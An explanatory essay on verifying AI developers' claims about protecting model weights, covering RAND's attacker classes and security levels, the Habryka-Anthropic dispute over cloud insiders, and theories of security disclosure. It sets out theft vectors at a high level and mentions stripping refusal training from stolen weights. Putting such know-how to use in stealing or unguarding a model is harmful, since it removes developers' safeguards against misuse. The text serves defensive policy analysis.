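# How AI developers' security claims can be checked without helping attackers

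## Model weights, their possible thieves and the kinds of security claim

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts billions of them until the model gives useful answers, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's involvement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret and publish statements about how well they protect them. Outsiders can rarely test these statements, and the details they would need could also help a thief. Companies, auditors, governments and security researchers disagree about how to solve this problem.

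The main public study of the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five colleagues wrote in 2024 for the American research organisation RAND. RAND concentrated on the weights because they hold the result of nearly all the money spent on a model. Press and academic estimates put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million, while running a finished model of that period cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). A thief pays only the running cost, but also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and a thief might infer it from the weights.

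Someone who steals a model's weights can escape the developer's safeguards. Many of these depend on the company running the model on its own servers, where it can filter questions and answers, record who asks what, and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic could ban users whose work with its model Claude might have supported biological weapons, because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees. A copy on somebody else's machine lacks these protections. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. These are copied along with the model, but Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a thief can remove them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the thief could then distribute the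 stripped version at scale. A thief also has less reason for restraint than a company, since the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits with keeping developers careful do not affect someone who works in secret.

How much a theft would matter depends on what people can already download. Some companies publish their weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot claims that its open model Kimi K3 beats some closed models on certain tasks but concedes that the best closed models remain ahead. RAND examined what protecting weights would take but did not decide which models deserve protection.

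The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing incidents at Mistral and Meta. This short public record is weak evidence that theft is rare, because government experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. Developers treat the threat as real. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired from the CIA to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

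A model can also be taken without copying its weights. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, so securing the weights does not prevent it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that US agencies had accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation. A company's research methods can leak too, sometimes in a brief conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observed that weights, by contrast, form a single digital artefact. This makes it easier to specify what a developer should protect.

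### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and assembled 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- compromising passwords and other credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system, for instance through a less secure copy of the weights
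- attacks specific to AI, distillation among them
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence: bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these attack methods somewhere. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software defences can still lose its weights if someone bribes an engineer.

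RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which class each level should stop. The last column below gives the experts' estimate for one of the 38 vectors, finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs the model.

| Class of attacker | Size of the operation | Level meant to stop it | Estimated chance of success |
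|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited training, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Under 20% |
| Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | 20–40% |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with fewer means | SL3 | 60–80% |
| Standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 | 60–80% |
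| Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Over 80% |

An insider here is a person with legitimate access to the organisation's systems. RAND quoted the two ends of the last column in its press release. The experts assumed a victim with only SL1 defences and counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker nearer to the weights, even if many steps remained, so these scores are not the odds of losing the weights. The scores are also rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much more about criminals than about states.

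The same disagreement affects RAND's benchmarks, which list the minimum measures a system would need at each level. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2. For SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would already stop everybody to thinking no system could seriously hinder a leading state. RAND's wording is therefore more cautious for SL5. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was unattainable for the time being, and its summary suggested that some of the missing protections might take five years. Work towards SL5 has since produced a design for purpose-built facilities, in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, and a draft rulebook, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). RAND also published a list of SL3 controls in 2026.

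### Where the leading developers stand

Outsiders have offered several estimates of the level developers have reached, with little published evidence for any of them. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well below that. She noted that no public source states the levels. Two months later *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) said that no company met SL3. By mid-2026 the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the leading companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3.

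The most recent figure is from December 2026, when the Financial Times reported security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the US National Security Council, said that the two companies had not fully reached SL3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). In the replies reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic said that defence against advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment, OpenAI said that it uses multiple layers of protection, and neither named a level.

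These estimates cluster around SL3, which is some reason to take them seriously. But nobody has published the assessments behind the newest estimate, so readers cannot tell whether the assessors checked each item on RAND's list or only judged which attackers would get in. A firmer finding is that none of these sources puts a whole company at SL4, the level at which ordinary state operations should fail.

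### Four kinds of security claim

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Every policy it compared commits the developer to securing model weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. Developers make four kinds of claim about how they do this: claims about outcomes, controls, processes and conformity with a standard. Different evidence would disprove each kind.

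An outcome claim names the attackers a developer says it can stop. xAI, for example, has said that its measures suffice to keep critical model information from being "stolen by a motivated non-state actor". Zach Stein-Perlman, who quotes the statement in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, finds it very implausible and notes that xAI gave no justification. Anthropic's claim for its ASL-3 Security Standard is also an outcome claim. A single theft by one of the named attackers would refute such a claim, but the company might not notice the theft, and the public would learn of it only if somebody talked or the weights appeared online. A red team, people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses, could also refute the claim by reaching the weights on a criminal gang's budget, but it needs the company's permission to try. Confirming an outcome claim is much harder,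 because years without a known theft could mean that the defences are strong, that no serious attacker has tested them, or that a theft went unnoticed.

A control claim describes a protection that is in place. *Closing the AI Security Gap* picks out two from Anthropic's risk report of February 2026: the company's machines run only approved programs, and its network limits how fast data can flow out. Because weights are so large, the limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes about eleven and a half days to leave. A simpler example is a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights; RAND's SL3 list includes multiparty authorisation of this sort. A server not covered by the speed limit would disprove the claim about outflow, and a log entry showing access with a single approval would disprove the claim that two people must approve.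 An employee could find either, as could an auditor or a government inspector with access to settings and logs, but someone who has only the company's report could not. Control claims are precise, but all of them can be true while a thief gets in another way.

Process claims concern what a company does repeatedly or under set conditions, such as having outsiders test its defences every year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, says, for example, that a model needs extra safeguards during development if it reaches the "Critical" level of capability or OpenAI expects it to, even if the company never releases it. This claim would be false if staff developed a Critical model under ordinary protection. Those staff might know, and so might an auditor who could compare the list of internal models with their test results and protections. *Closing the AI Security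 Gap* points out that the rule could miss some internal models, because they may never undergo the tests that would show them to be Critical. The annual test of defences is easier to check, since the testers can confirm that it took place if their contract allows them to speak. But outsiders still wouldn't know what the testers found or whether the company fixed it.

Lastly, a company makes a conformity claim when it says that it meets a standard. Google DeepMind says that it has implemented SL2 security, as its own safety framework recommends, and Stein-Perlman finds this credible even though DeepMind offered no proof. Evidence that the company lacks a measure listed in the standard would count against such a claim. RAND's SL2 benchmark keeps weights exclusively on servers, so an auditor who found a copy on a researcher's laptop would have a strong objection. (Thiergart said in 2025 that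 weights in the industry were still sometimes stored on such laptops.) The company might reply that it reaches the same goal by other means, and RAND's text partly supports this reply, because it describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. "SL2" also names both a list of measures and the class of attackers that those measures should stop, so a company that says it has reached SL2 may be making a conformity claim or an outcome claim, and different evidence would refute each.

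### Verifiable for whom, and at what cost

A claim is verifiable for a particular party if that party could find it false with the evidence it can obtain. An auditor who can read the access logs can verify the two-person rule, but a newspaper reader can't, so calling a claim "verifiable" is incomplete without saying who can check it. Some claims are too vague for anybody to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' policies, found commitments so loosely worded that it was difficult to determine whether the companies had kept them.

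Better wording would fix a vague claim, but the newspaper reader still wouldn't have the logs. Publishing them could enlarge the attack surface, which is all the points, people and facts through which an attacker could get in. RAND made shrinking the attack surface the key theme of SL3 and quoted security researcher Mark Dowd's view that "the attack surface is the vulnerability" when the attacker is persistent.

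The details a sceptic would need to verify the two-person rule would also help a thief. These include which software records the approvals, who can give them, and what happens in an emergency when only one approver is available. A thief could look for flaws in the software, bribe the approvers, and might find a way round the rule in the emergency procedure. RAND's experts gave the most capable attackers in the syndicate-and-insider class a 60–80% chance of some success with bribery. Showing the evidence privately to an auditor reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because the auditor then also holds information worth stealing. RAND's list of 38 attack vectors includes vendors with access to information.

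RAND accepted that companies hold security information they cannot "responsibly" share with outsiders. It also warned against leaving everything to the companies, because one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company. The risk of sharing evidence depends on what it reveals. A diagram of the network around the weights could save a thief months of work, while the date of the last outside test would be of almost no use.

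## A public dispute over Anthropic's weight security

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Amazon, Google or Microsoft could take the weights of Anthropic's Claude models out of their own data centres, and that Anthropic had promised to prevent this. Two Anthropic employees replied. The exchange clarified what Anthropic had promised but did not establish whether a cloud company could take the weights, because Anthropic would not discuss its arrangements with those companies.

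### What Anthropic claimed in May 2025

Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the safeguards that its models require. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force during the dispute, required the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard for models including any that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To meet the standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". If it could not show this, it committed to restricting the model and, as a last resort, deleting the weights.

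Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed it. Anthropic's policy and the accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), sorted attackers as follows.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws |
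| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| "Basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have access to those systems or can request it |
| Corporate espionage teams | Insiders whom a state has compromised |
| Terrorist organisations | |

Anthropic introduced the distinction between the two kinds of insider on 14 May 2025. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude every sophisticated insider, whether or not a state was involved, and called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft,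 and that few employees could steal the weights. The amendment made ASL-3 narrower in this respect than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as cybercrime syndicates.

Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls and described four of them in some detail:

- **Limits on outbound data.** Anthropic called its cap on the speed of outgoing data preliminary and experimental, and expected only "over time" to set it low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult.
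- **Two-party control.** An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access then expires by itself.
- **Software control on staff devices.** Laptops and other devices run only approved programs, which blocks the less sophisticated kinds of malware.
- **Review of code changes.** Engineers must sign changes to the most sensitive code cryptographically, and some changes need extra reviewers.

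The report also briefly mentioned decoys that alert Anthropic when an intruder touches them. It put the share of staff working on security at 5.2%, just inside the 5–10% that the standard called for. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, but didn't state how many exceptions there were. Much of the later dispute concerned other companies' servers, which the report covered in one row of a table. Partners had to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, approval for access and protections against insider threats.

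### Habryka's case

Habryka started from the premise that a developer's weights are at most as safe as the data centres that run them. His argument then went as follows:

1. The RSP promises protection against corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for companies that host Claude.
2. Claude's weights are in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Habryka inferred this from the many regions in which Amazon and Google offered Claude, and from Microsoft's announcement that it would offer the model too.
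3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by having staff alter the access logs or quietly start a copy of Claude on a different machine.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against these teams, and is probably in breach of its policy.

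He also thought the cloud companies were not among the ten or so exceptionally capable groups that the policy excluded, because the theft would need neither a state's backing nor a new kind of attack. If Amazon and Google did count as exceptionally capable, he doubted that only about ten groups would qualify.

The public could check the wording of the promise and confirm that Claude was sold through all three clouds, but it had much less evidence about physical access. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in the data centres or access logs that the owners could not tamper with. He also cited an Anthropic paper on confidential inference, a way of running a model that hides it from the machine's operator, and said that most of its recommendations were not yet standard practice. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence about data centres in general, but it doesn't show how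 the machines running Claude were set up.

Habryka had sent Anthropic roughly the same analysis one or two months earlier. He published it on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. He added that he suspected, though he stressed he wasn't confident, that Microsoft's weaker security would let in many more attackers. He objected that Anthropic's practice didn't match its written policy, but he did not call its choice especially reckless.

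### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployments, including those in the cloud. He wrote that it had made no exceptions, and he agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He could not comment on specific partnerships.

Habryka then asked, more narrowly, whether Clinton was confident that none of the cloud companies could extract the weights, even if a senior executive wanted it done. If so, Habryka would accept that Anthropic was keeping its commitment. With only Clinton's word to go on, he remained sceptical, but he acknowledged that a company may have to expose more attack surface to give outsiders something they can verify. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly in private that the May amendment on insiders dealt with the concern, and added some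 remarks off the record.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, publicly made the same point about the amendment. He thought the RSP did not cover the threat Habryka described. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their own partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at AI's level of capability then. For models at that level, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that danger.

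Clinton's and Karnofsky's public replies are compatible, because Clinton said where Anthropic applies the standard and Karnofsky said which attackers it covers. If both were right, an Amazon executive might be able to take the weights without Anthropic having broken its policy. Neither publicly claimed that such an attempt would fail.

Habryka thought an attempt was unlikely. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. A critic on social media objected that the theft would be a felony and could send executives to prison. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had risked much the same when they cheated on emissions tests. He also argued that the probability did not matter, because Anthropic had promised protection against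 whole classes of attacker and had not exempted those with little reason to try. That is the natural reading of the policy, though the low probability does make the risk less alarming.

### What "insider" meant

Most of the exchange was about the meaning of "insider". Karnofsky used it for anyone with authorised access, whoever employed them. He considered this a natural category because such people are hard to defend against for the same reasons everywhere, and because companies already have their own motives for keeping their number small. He cited a definition by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. He argued that under Karnofsky's definition, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival company's chief executive and still comply with its policy, because the executive would then be an insider.

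The policy's text mostly supports Habryka. The footnote on insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic's explanation of the amendment referred to the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. Karnofsky's best evidence is the definition of a sophisticated insider, which depends on access to certain systems and doesn't mention the person's employer. Usage in RAND's study is less clear. Someone in the discussion searched it and found that nearly every passage on insider threats mentioned only employees, but one gave employees merely as an example. Habryka had also asked between five and fifteen people and two AI models, and reported that they agreed with him. He chose whom to ask, so their agreement adds only a little support.

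The definition greatly affects how many people fall outside the promise. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 sophisticated insiders, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and that insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those outside it. But the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, and Habryka pointed out that data-centre executives have such access even if nobody has authorised them to touch the weights. Karnofsky then said that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights and did not know why the footnote was worded differently.

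This concession created a problem for Anthropic's defence. If an insider is anyone who can get at the machines, the policy exempts many people whom few readers would have called insiders. If an insider must have authorised access to the weights, most cloud executives are not insiders, and Anthropic has to be highly protected against them. Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the same machines without authorisation would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but he was not personally confident of this.

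A broad exemption could also weaken the promised protection against ordinary criminals. One participant observed that cybercrime groups commonly break in by hijacking an insider's account, so a company weak against a large group of insiders may be weak against criminals too. Anthropic's two-party rule helps here because a thief with one hijacked account would still need somebody else's approval. How well this works depends partly on the exceptions that Anthropic was still trying to reduce.

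Both sides could argue in public because anyone could read the policy, the amendment and RAND's study, but they had no independent party to settle the dispute. Under Anthropic's rules, its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decides what an unintentionally ambiguous passage means, and the company then aims to clarify it in the next update. Habryka was 75% confident that a neutral third party would side with him. Karnofsky remained unconvinced that his own reading was the unusual one, though he was not confident either, and said he would push for a clarification or revision.

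### What nobody outside could examine

The other half of the dispute concerned facts about particular buildings and machines, such as whether unencrypted weights are ever in memory that a technician could reach, who can open the racks, and whether Anthropic would notice if someone altered the logs. Nobody can settle these questions from the wording of the RSP.

One participant did cite some public evidence, arguing that physical access to a server is not the same as access to its data. The example was Amazon's Nitro System, hardware that Amazon designed for its cloud servers so that none of its staff can read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. He believed that a mildly sophisticated team could read Claude's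 weights from a typical rack.

The NCC Group review is evidence against the simplest version of Habryka's scenario, in which an executive walks up to a machine and logs in. It is weaker evidence against a version in which a team can take the machine apart, and the participant did not mention any test against such a team. The participant also treated Amazon as representative of every competently run cloud company, a large assumption given Habryka's worries about Microsoft. Anthropic had included attacks on cloud providers in its list of threats, so it had at least considered a break-in by that route. But an executive may be able to order people to switch off defences that an outside hacker would have to get past.

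Somebody would have needed access to Anthropic's configuration and the cloud companies' sites to settle the dispute, and probably the consent of both. Publishing full details would help a thief. A yes to Habryka's question would have revealed very little, but if Anthropic answered such questions only when the answer was yes, attackers could infer where to look when it stayed silent.

### The audits Anthropic planned and the results it published

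The RSP already contained a way for outsiders to examine such facts in private. Its ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to develop plans to audit its security programme. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent validation of its threat and risk assessment, checks on whether a sample of controls worked in practice, and regular tests by expert red teams. It also had to document how models on a partner's servers would meet the same criteria. An auditor who sampled controls at a cloud site could have tested much of what Habryka was asking about. The policy required Anthropic to share the findings with its own management but did not commit it to publishing them.

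The ASL-3 report of May 2025 gave the public only an outline of this work. Anthropic wrote that outside partners had reviewed its threat models and that auditors had examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It did not name the auditors or say what they had found. An audit of a design can show that the planned controls make sense, but not that staff follow them. Anthropic also listed several general security certifications. The closest to the planned sampling was SOC 2 Type 2, in which an auditor tests over several months whether a company's controls work. Anthropic did not say in the report whether that audit had covered the new ASL-3 measures or the machines at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

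The RSP provided for one other outside check. Roughly once a year, a third party would review whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review would not assess "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the required report on its safeguards and that the chief executive had approved it, but would not have to consider whether a cloud company could take the weights.

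### How the promise changed in 2026

Three months after the dispute, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Habryka had suggested three changes, in order of preference: openly exempt the major cloud companies, replace the word "insider", or at least define it clearly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the list of attackers that the argument had depended on, without making any of these changes.

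For models that could help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that every developer in the industry make a strong argument that theft of the weights will not make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require precautions against "opportunistic theft". Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee it. The new policy no longer mentions corporate espionage teams by name. It describes the ASL-3 protections as a set of measures and does not repeat the classes of attacker that they should stop, though a reader might argue that the old promise still applies because Anthropic made it when it introduced those protections.

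Anthropic's policy now discusses insiders mainly in connection with much more capable models, those that could automate the work of large research teams. It recommends that developers of such models be able to restrain even malicious insiders with the highest access. It gives employees and contractors as examples, up to and including the chief executive, and elsewhere counts AI systems as insiders. It doesn't mention the staff of cloud companies. It does address theft by rivals, recommending security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 against the strongest plausible attackers who are not subject to a credible safety regime for the industry. Anthropic adds that companies inside such a regime need not guard their weights against one another. If Google and Microsoft joined one, the recommendation would no longer cover Habryka's scenario.

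Anthropic explained that specific lists of controls had proved too rigid for future models, and that it preferred to set out what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should address. Karnofsky had similarly concluded during the dispute that so much detail in the policy was probably unwise. Security measures do go out of date, which supports this approach. But Habryka could accuse Anthropic of a breach only because the old policy named corporate espionage teams, and an accusation based on the phrase "opportunistic theft" would be much harder to support.

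In exchange, the new policy requires more regular disclosure. Announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its security measures and how well they work, but it may remove passages that could help an attacker or that contracts with other companies oblige it to keep secret. Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if the public report omits important information *and* the models are "highly capable", which in version 3.0 meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one. The reviewers receive a version with few or no redactions and publish their comments, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. For less capable models, Anthropic can heavily redact its account of cloud security without an outside review.

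Later amendments barely changed the wording on security but strengthened the review. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on the policy, the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also requires the company to disclose that each redaction exists. However, Anthropic narrowed its own employees' access to the full report. In version 3.0 it had promised the unredacted text to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 promises that text to at least 200 employees and gives staff with regular clearance a minimally redacted copy. The Trust can request a review of a single section, in private if it wishes, so it could have reviewers examine only the passages on weight security. However, the policy requires reviewers to be expert in testing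 models for dangerous capabilities and does not require experience in computer security. Reviewers can put follow-up questions to Anthropic, but the policy does not entitle them to inspect a data centre.

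## The case for keeping security details confidential

A developer can give four reasons for withholding details of its defences. Each detail may make a thief's work easier, contracts with partners may forbid disclosure, some details are trade secrets, and a published description soon goes out of date.

The main argument for keeping security details confidential is that disclosing them would make a thief's work easier. A thief needs only one way to reach the model's weights, while the company has to close all of them. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker would find one of them after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tested for a million hours would find only about a thousand, and would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand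 chance of having found the one the attacker uses. A network diagram or a list of the company's software would shorten the attacker's search by showing where to look.

The other three reasons are more practical. A cloud company may insist that a developer not discuss the company's buildings, which other customers also depend on. Anthropic's Jason Clinton declined to discuss such partnerships. A description of how a developer spreads a model across its chips might help a rival cut costs. And security teams keep changing their systems, so last year's description could mislead readers who rely on it.

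Developers sometimes leave out details for other reasons. In its 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic summarised many of its security measures because, it said, space was short and security professionals already knew them. It did cite safety when it withheld details of the weapons threats it had prioritised, because publishing the details might encourage people to attempt such attacks.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

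Many computer security experts distrust secrecy, and their slogan is "no security through obscurity". The idea goes back to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The best known is that the system must not require secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", as the English translation *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* puts it. Kerckhoffs also required a key that the correspondents could change at will.

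Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's designer should assume that the enemy has the design but not the key. An army that loses a cipher machine can't easily replace every other machine of the same design, but it can choose a new key. The principle doesn't require anyone to publish the design. Modern encryption on the internet goes further, using a public method that anyone may attack and a private key for each user.

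By this standard, a developer should be able to reveal that two people must approve access to its weights. A thief who knows the rule still lacks the security keys and the second approver. But a company's security also involves many details that are neither design nor key, such as alarm settings, the layout of a building and the names of administrators. One way to extend Kerckhoffs's idea to them is to ask how quickly the company could change a detail that leaked. It can replace a password in minutes and an alarm setting perhaps in a day, but moving a data centre takes years. The company may have good reason to withhold the floor plan, but it would be unwise to let the safety of the weights depend on its secrecy.

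### Swire's model of disclosure

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, tried to explain why computer experts favour openness while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asked how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases:

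| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: the information is already available | Open source: outsiders find flaws and everybody gets the repair |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell trusted defenders only |

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the theory, explains what determines how much disclosure helps attackers. It gives the example of a pit hidden under leaves, which works well against the first trespasser but much less well once somebody has seen it and told others. A hidden defence therefore loses value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. These conditions all apply to firewalls and mass-market software. At the time, the US military was reporting more than 10,000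 attacks a month on its computers, and a hacker who ruined one copy of a program could try again on another.

A hidden camera stays useful for longer because an intruder can walk past it without discovering it. Swire concluded that wiretaps, intrusion alarms and other surveillance benefit from secrecy even on networks that attackers probe constantly.

Disclosure helps defenders most when many separate organisations use the same defence, nobody can inform them all without also informing attackers, and no central authority can order a repair. It helps least in an organisation like an army, which can identify its own members and give them orders.

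Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought it was harder than Swire's model allowed to estimate how much an attacker learns from an attack. A defender who underestimates this will make bad decisions, for example by assuming that the attacker's next step will take weeks. Shostack added that nobody knows how well information circulates among criminals, so a company may be keeping secret something they already know. Swire agreed that attackers' learning was often hard to estimate, and named surveillance as the one clear case for secrecy.

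In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) disputed that hidden traps could protect software, arguing that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this argument fails when the program runs on somebody else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. Both points apply to AI developers. A thief can buy the same commercial firewall as the developer and practise on it at home, but can't rehearse on the developer's network without risking discovery.

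### Anderson's argument that open and closed systems can be equal

Anderson's paper of 2002 approached the question mathematically. He started from a standard model of software testing, in which testers find the obvious flaws quickly and the obscure ones slowly. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance that a system fails in the next hour is roughly

*K* / *t*,

where *K* depends on how good the system was to begin with. Suppose that *K* is 1 and that the testers have worked for 10,000 hours. An attacker will then need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw.

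Suppose the designer hides the code, and this makes each flaw five times harder to find. The testers' 10,000 hours then find only as many flaws as 2,000 hours with the code would, so more flaws remain. An attacker with the code would find one of them in about 2,000 hours, but without it the attacker takes five times as long, which is 10,000 hours again. Secrecy slows both sides equally, so it doesn't change the result.

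*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later chapter by Anderson, lists the assumptions behind this result: the system has enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws are independent and identically distributed, people discover them at random, and somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson wanted to direct attention to the ways real systems depart from these assumptions.

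The calculation also holds only if secrecy slows testers as much as attackers. Anderson considered a company whose staff test a product with full access before it goes to outside testers who cannot see the code. He argued that tens of thousands of outside testers would soon do so much more testing than the staff that the staff's better access would hardly matter.

An AI developer has no comparable crowd testing the network around its weights. Most of the testers are its own employees and the specialists it hires, and it can show all of them the diagrams. In the example above, secrecy then doesn't reduce the value of their 10,000 hours but still makes the attacker five times slower, so the attacker needs about 50,000 hours. This is probably the best theoretical argument for confidentiality. Publishing the details would improve security only if it led to more than five times as much useful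 testing, which seems unlikely because outsiders aren't allowed to attack a private network, even if they can read about it.

But the argument depends on the quality of the private testing. Anderson observed that evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders. He cited the processors that banks use to protect the PINs of cash cards. For most of their roughly 20 years, their design was relatively obscure and few people outside the payment industry had examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The banks had assumed the processors were free of flaws because few people had looked for any, and an AI developer that keeps the details of its network secret could make the same mistake.

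### What changes when the target is a set of weights

An attacker can test the outer defences repeatedly with little effort, by sending staff thousands of deceptive emails or probing the company's public servers, and learn from the failures. Secrecy about these defences will therefore not last long. Attempts on the machines that hold the weights are rarer, because the attacker must first get inside and may lose that access if the company notices. These attempts are closer to Swire's first-time attack, so hidden alarms should work better on these machines.

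Attackers probably vary in how much they share what they learn. Members of a state agency can tell one another everything, while a criminal gang that has found a way in has reason to keep it from other gangs. Even when attackers share, a technique that depends on the quirks of one developer's network may not work on another's.

Disclosure would help defenders less than it does with popular software, because no other organisation runs the same network. The developer can also identify its own staff and order them to make repairs, much as an army can. Other AI developers would still benefit from its ideas. Anthropic said it hoped its ASL-3 report would help companies trying to build similar protections. They need a description of the method, and the developer can give them any sensitive settings privately, as in Swire's information-sharing case.

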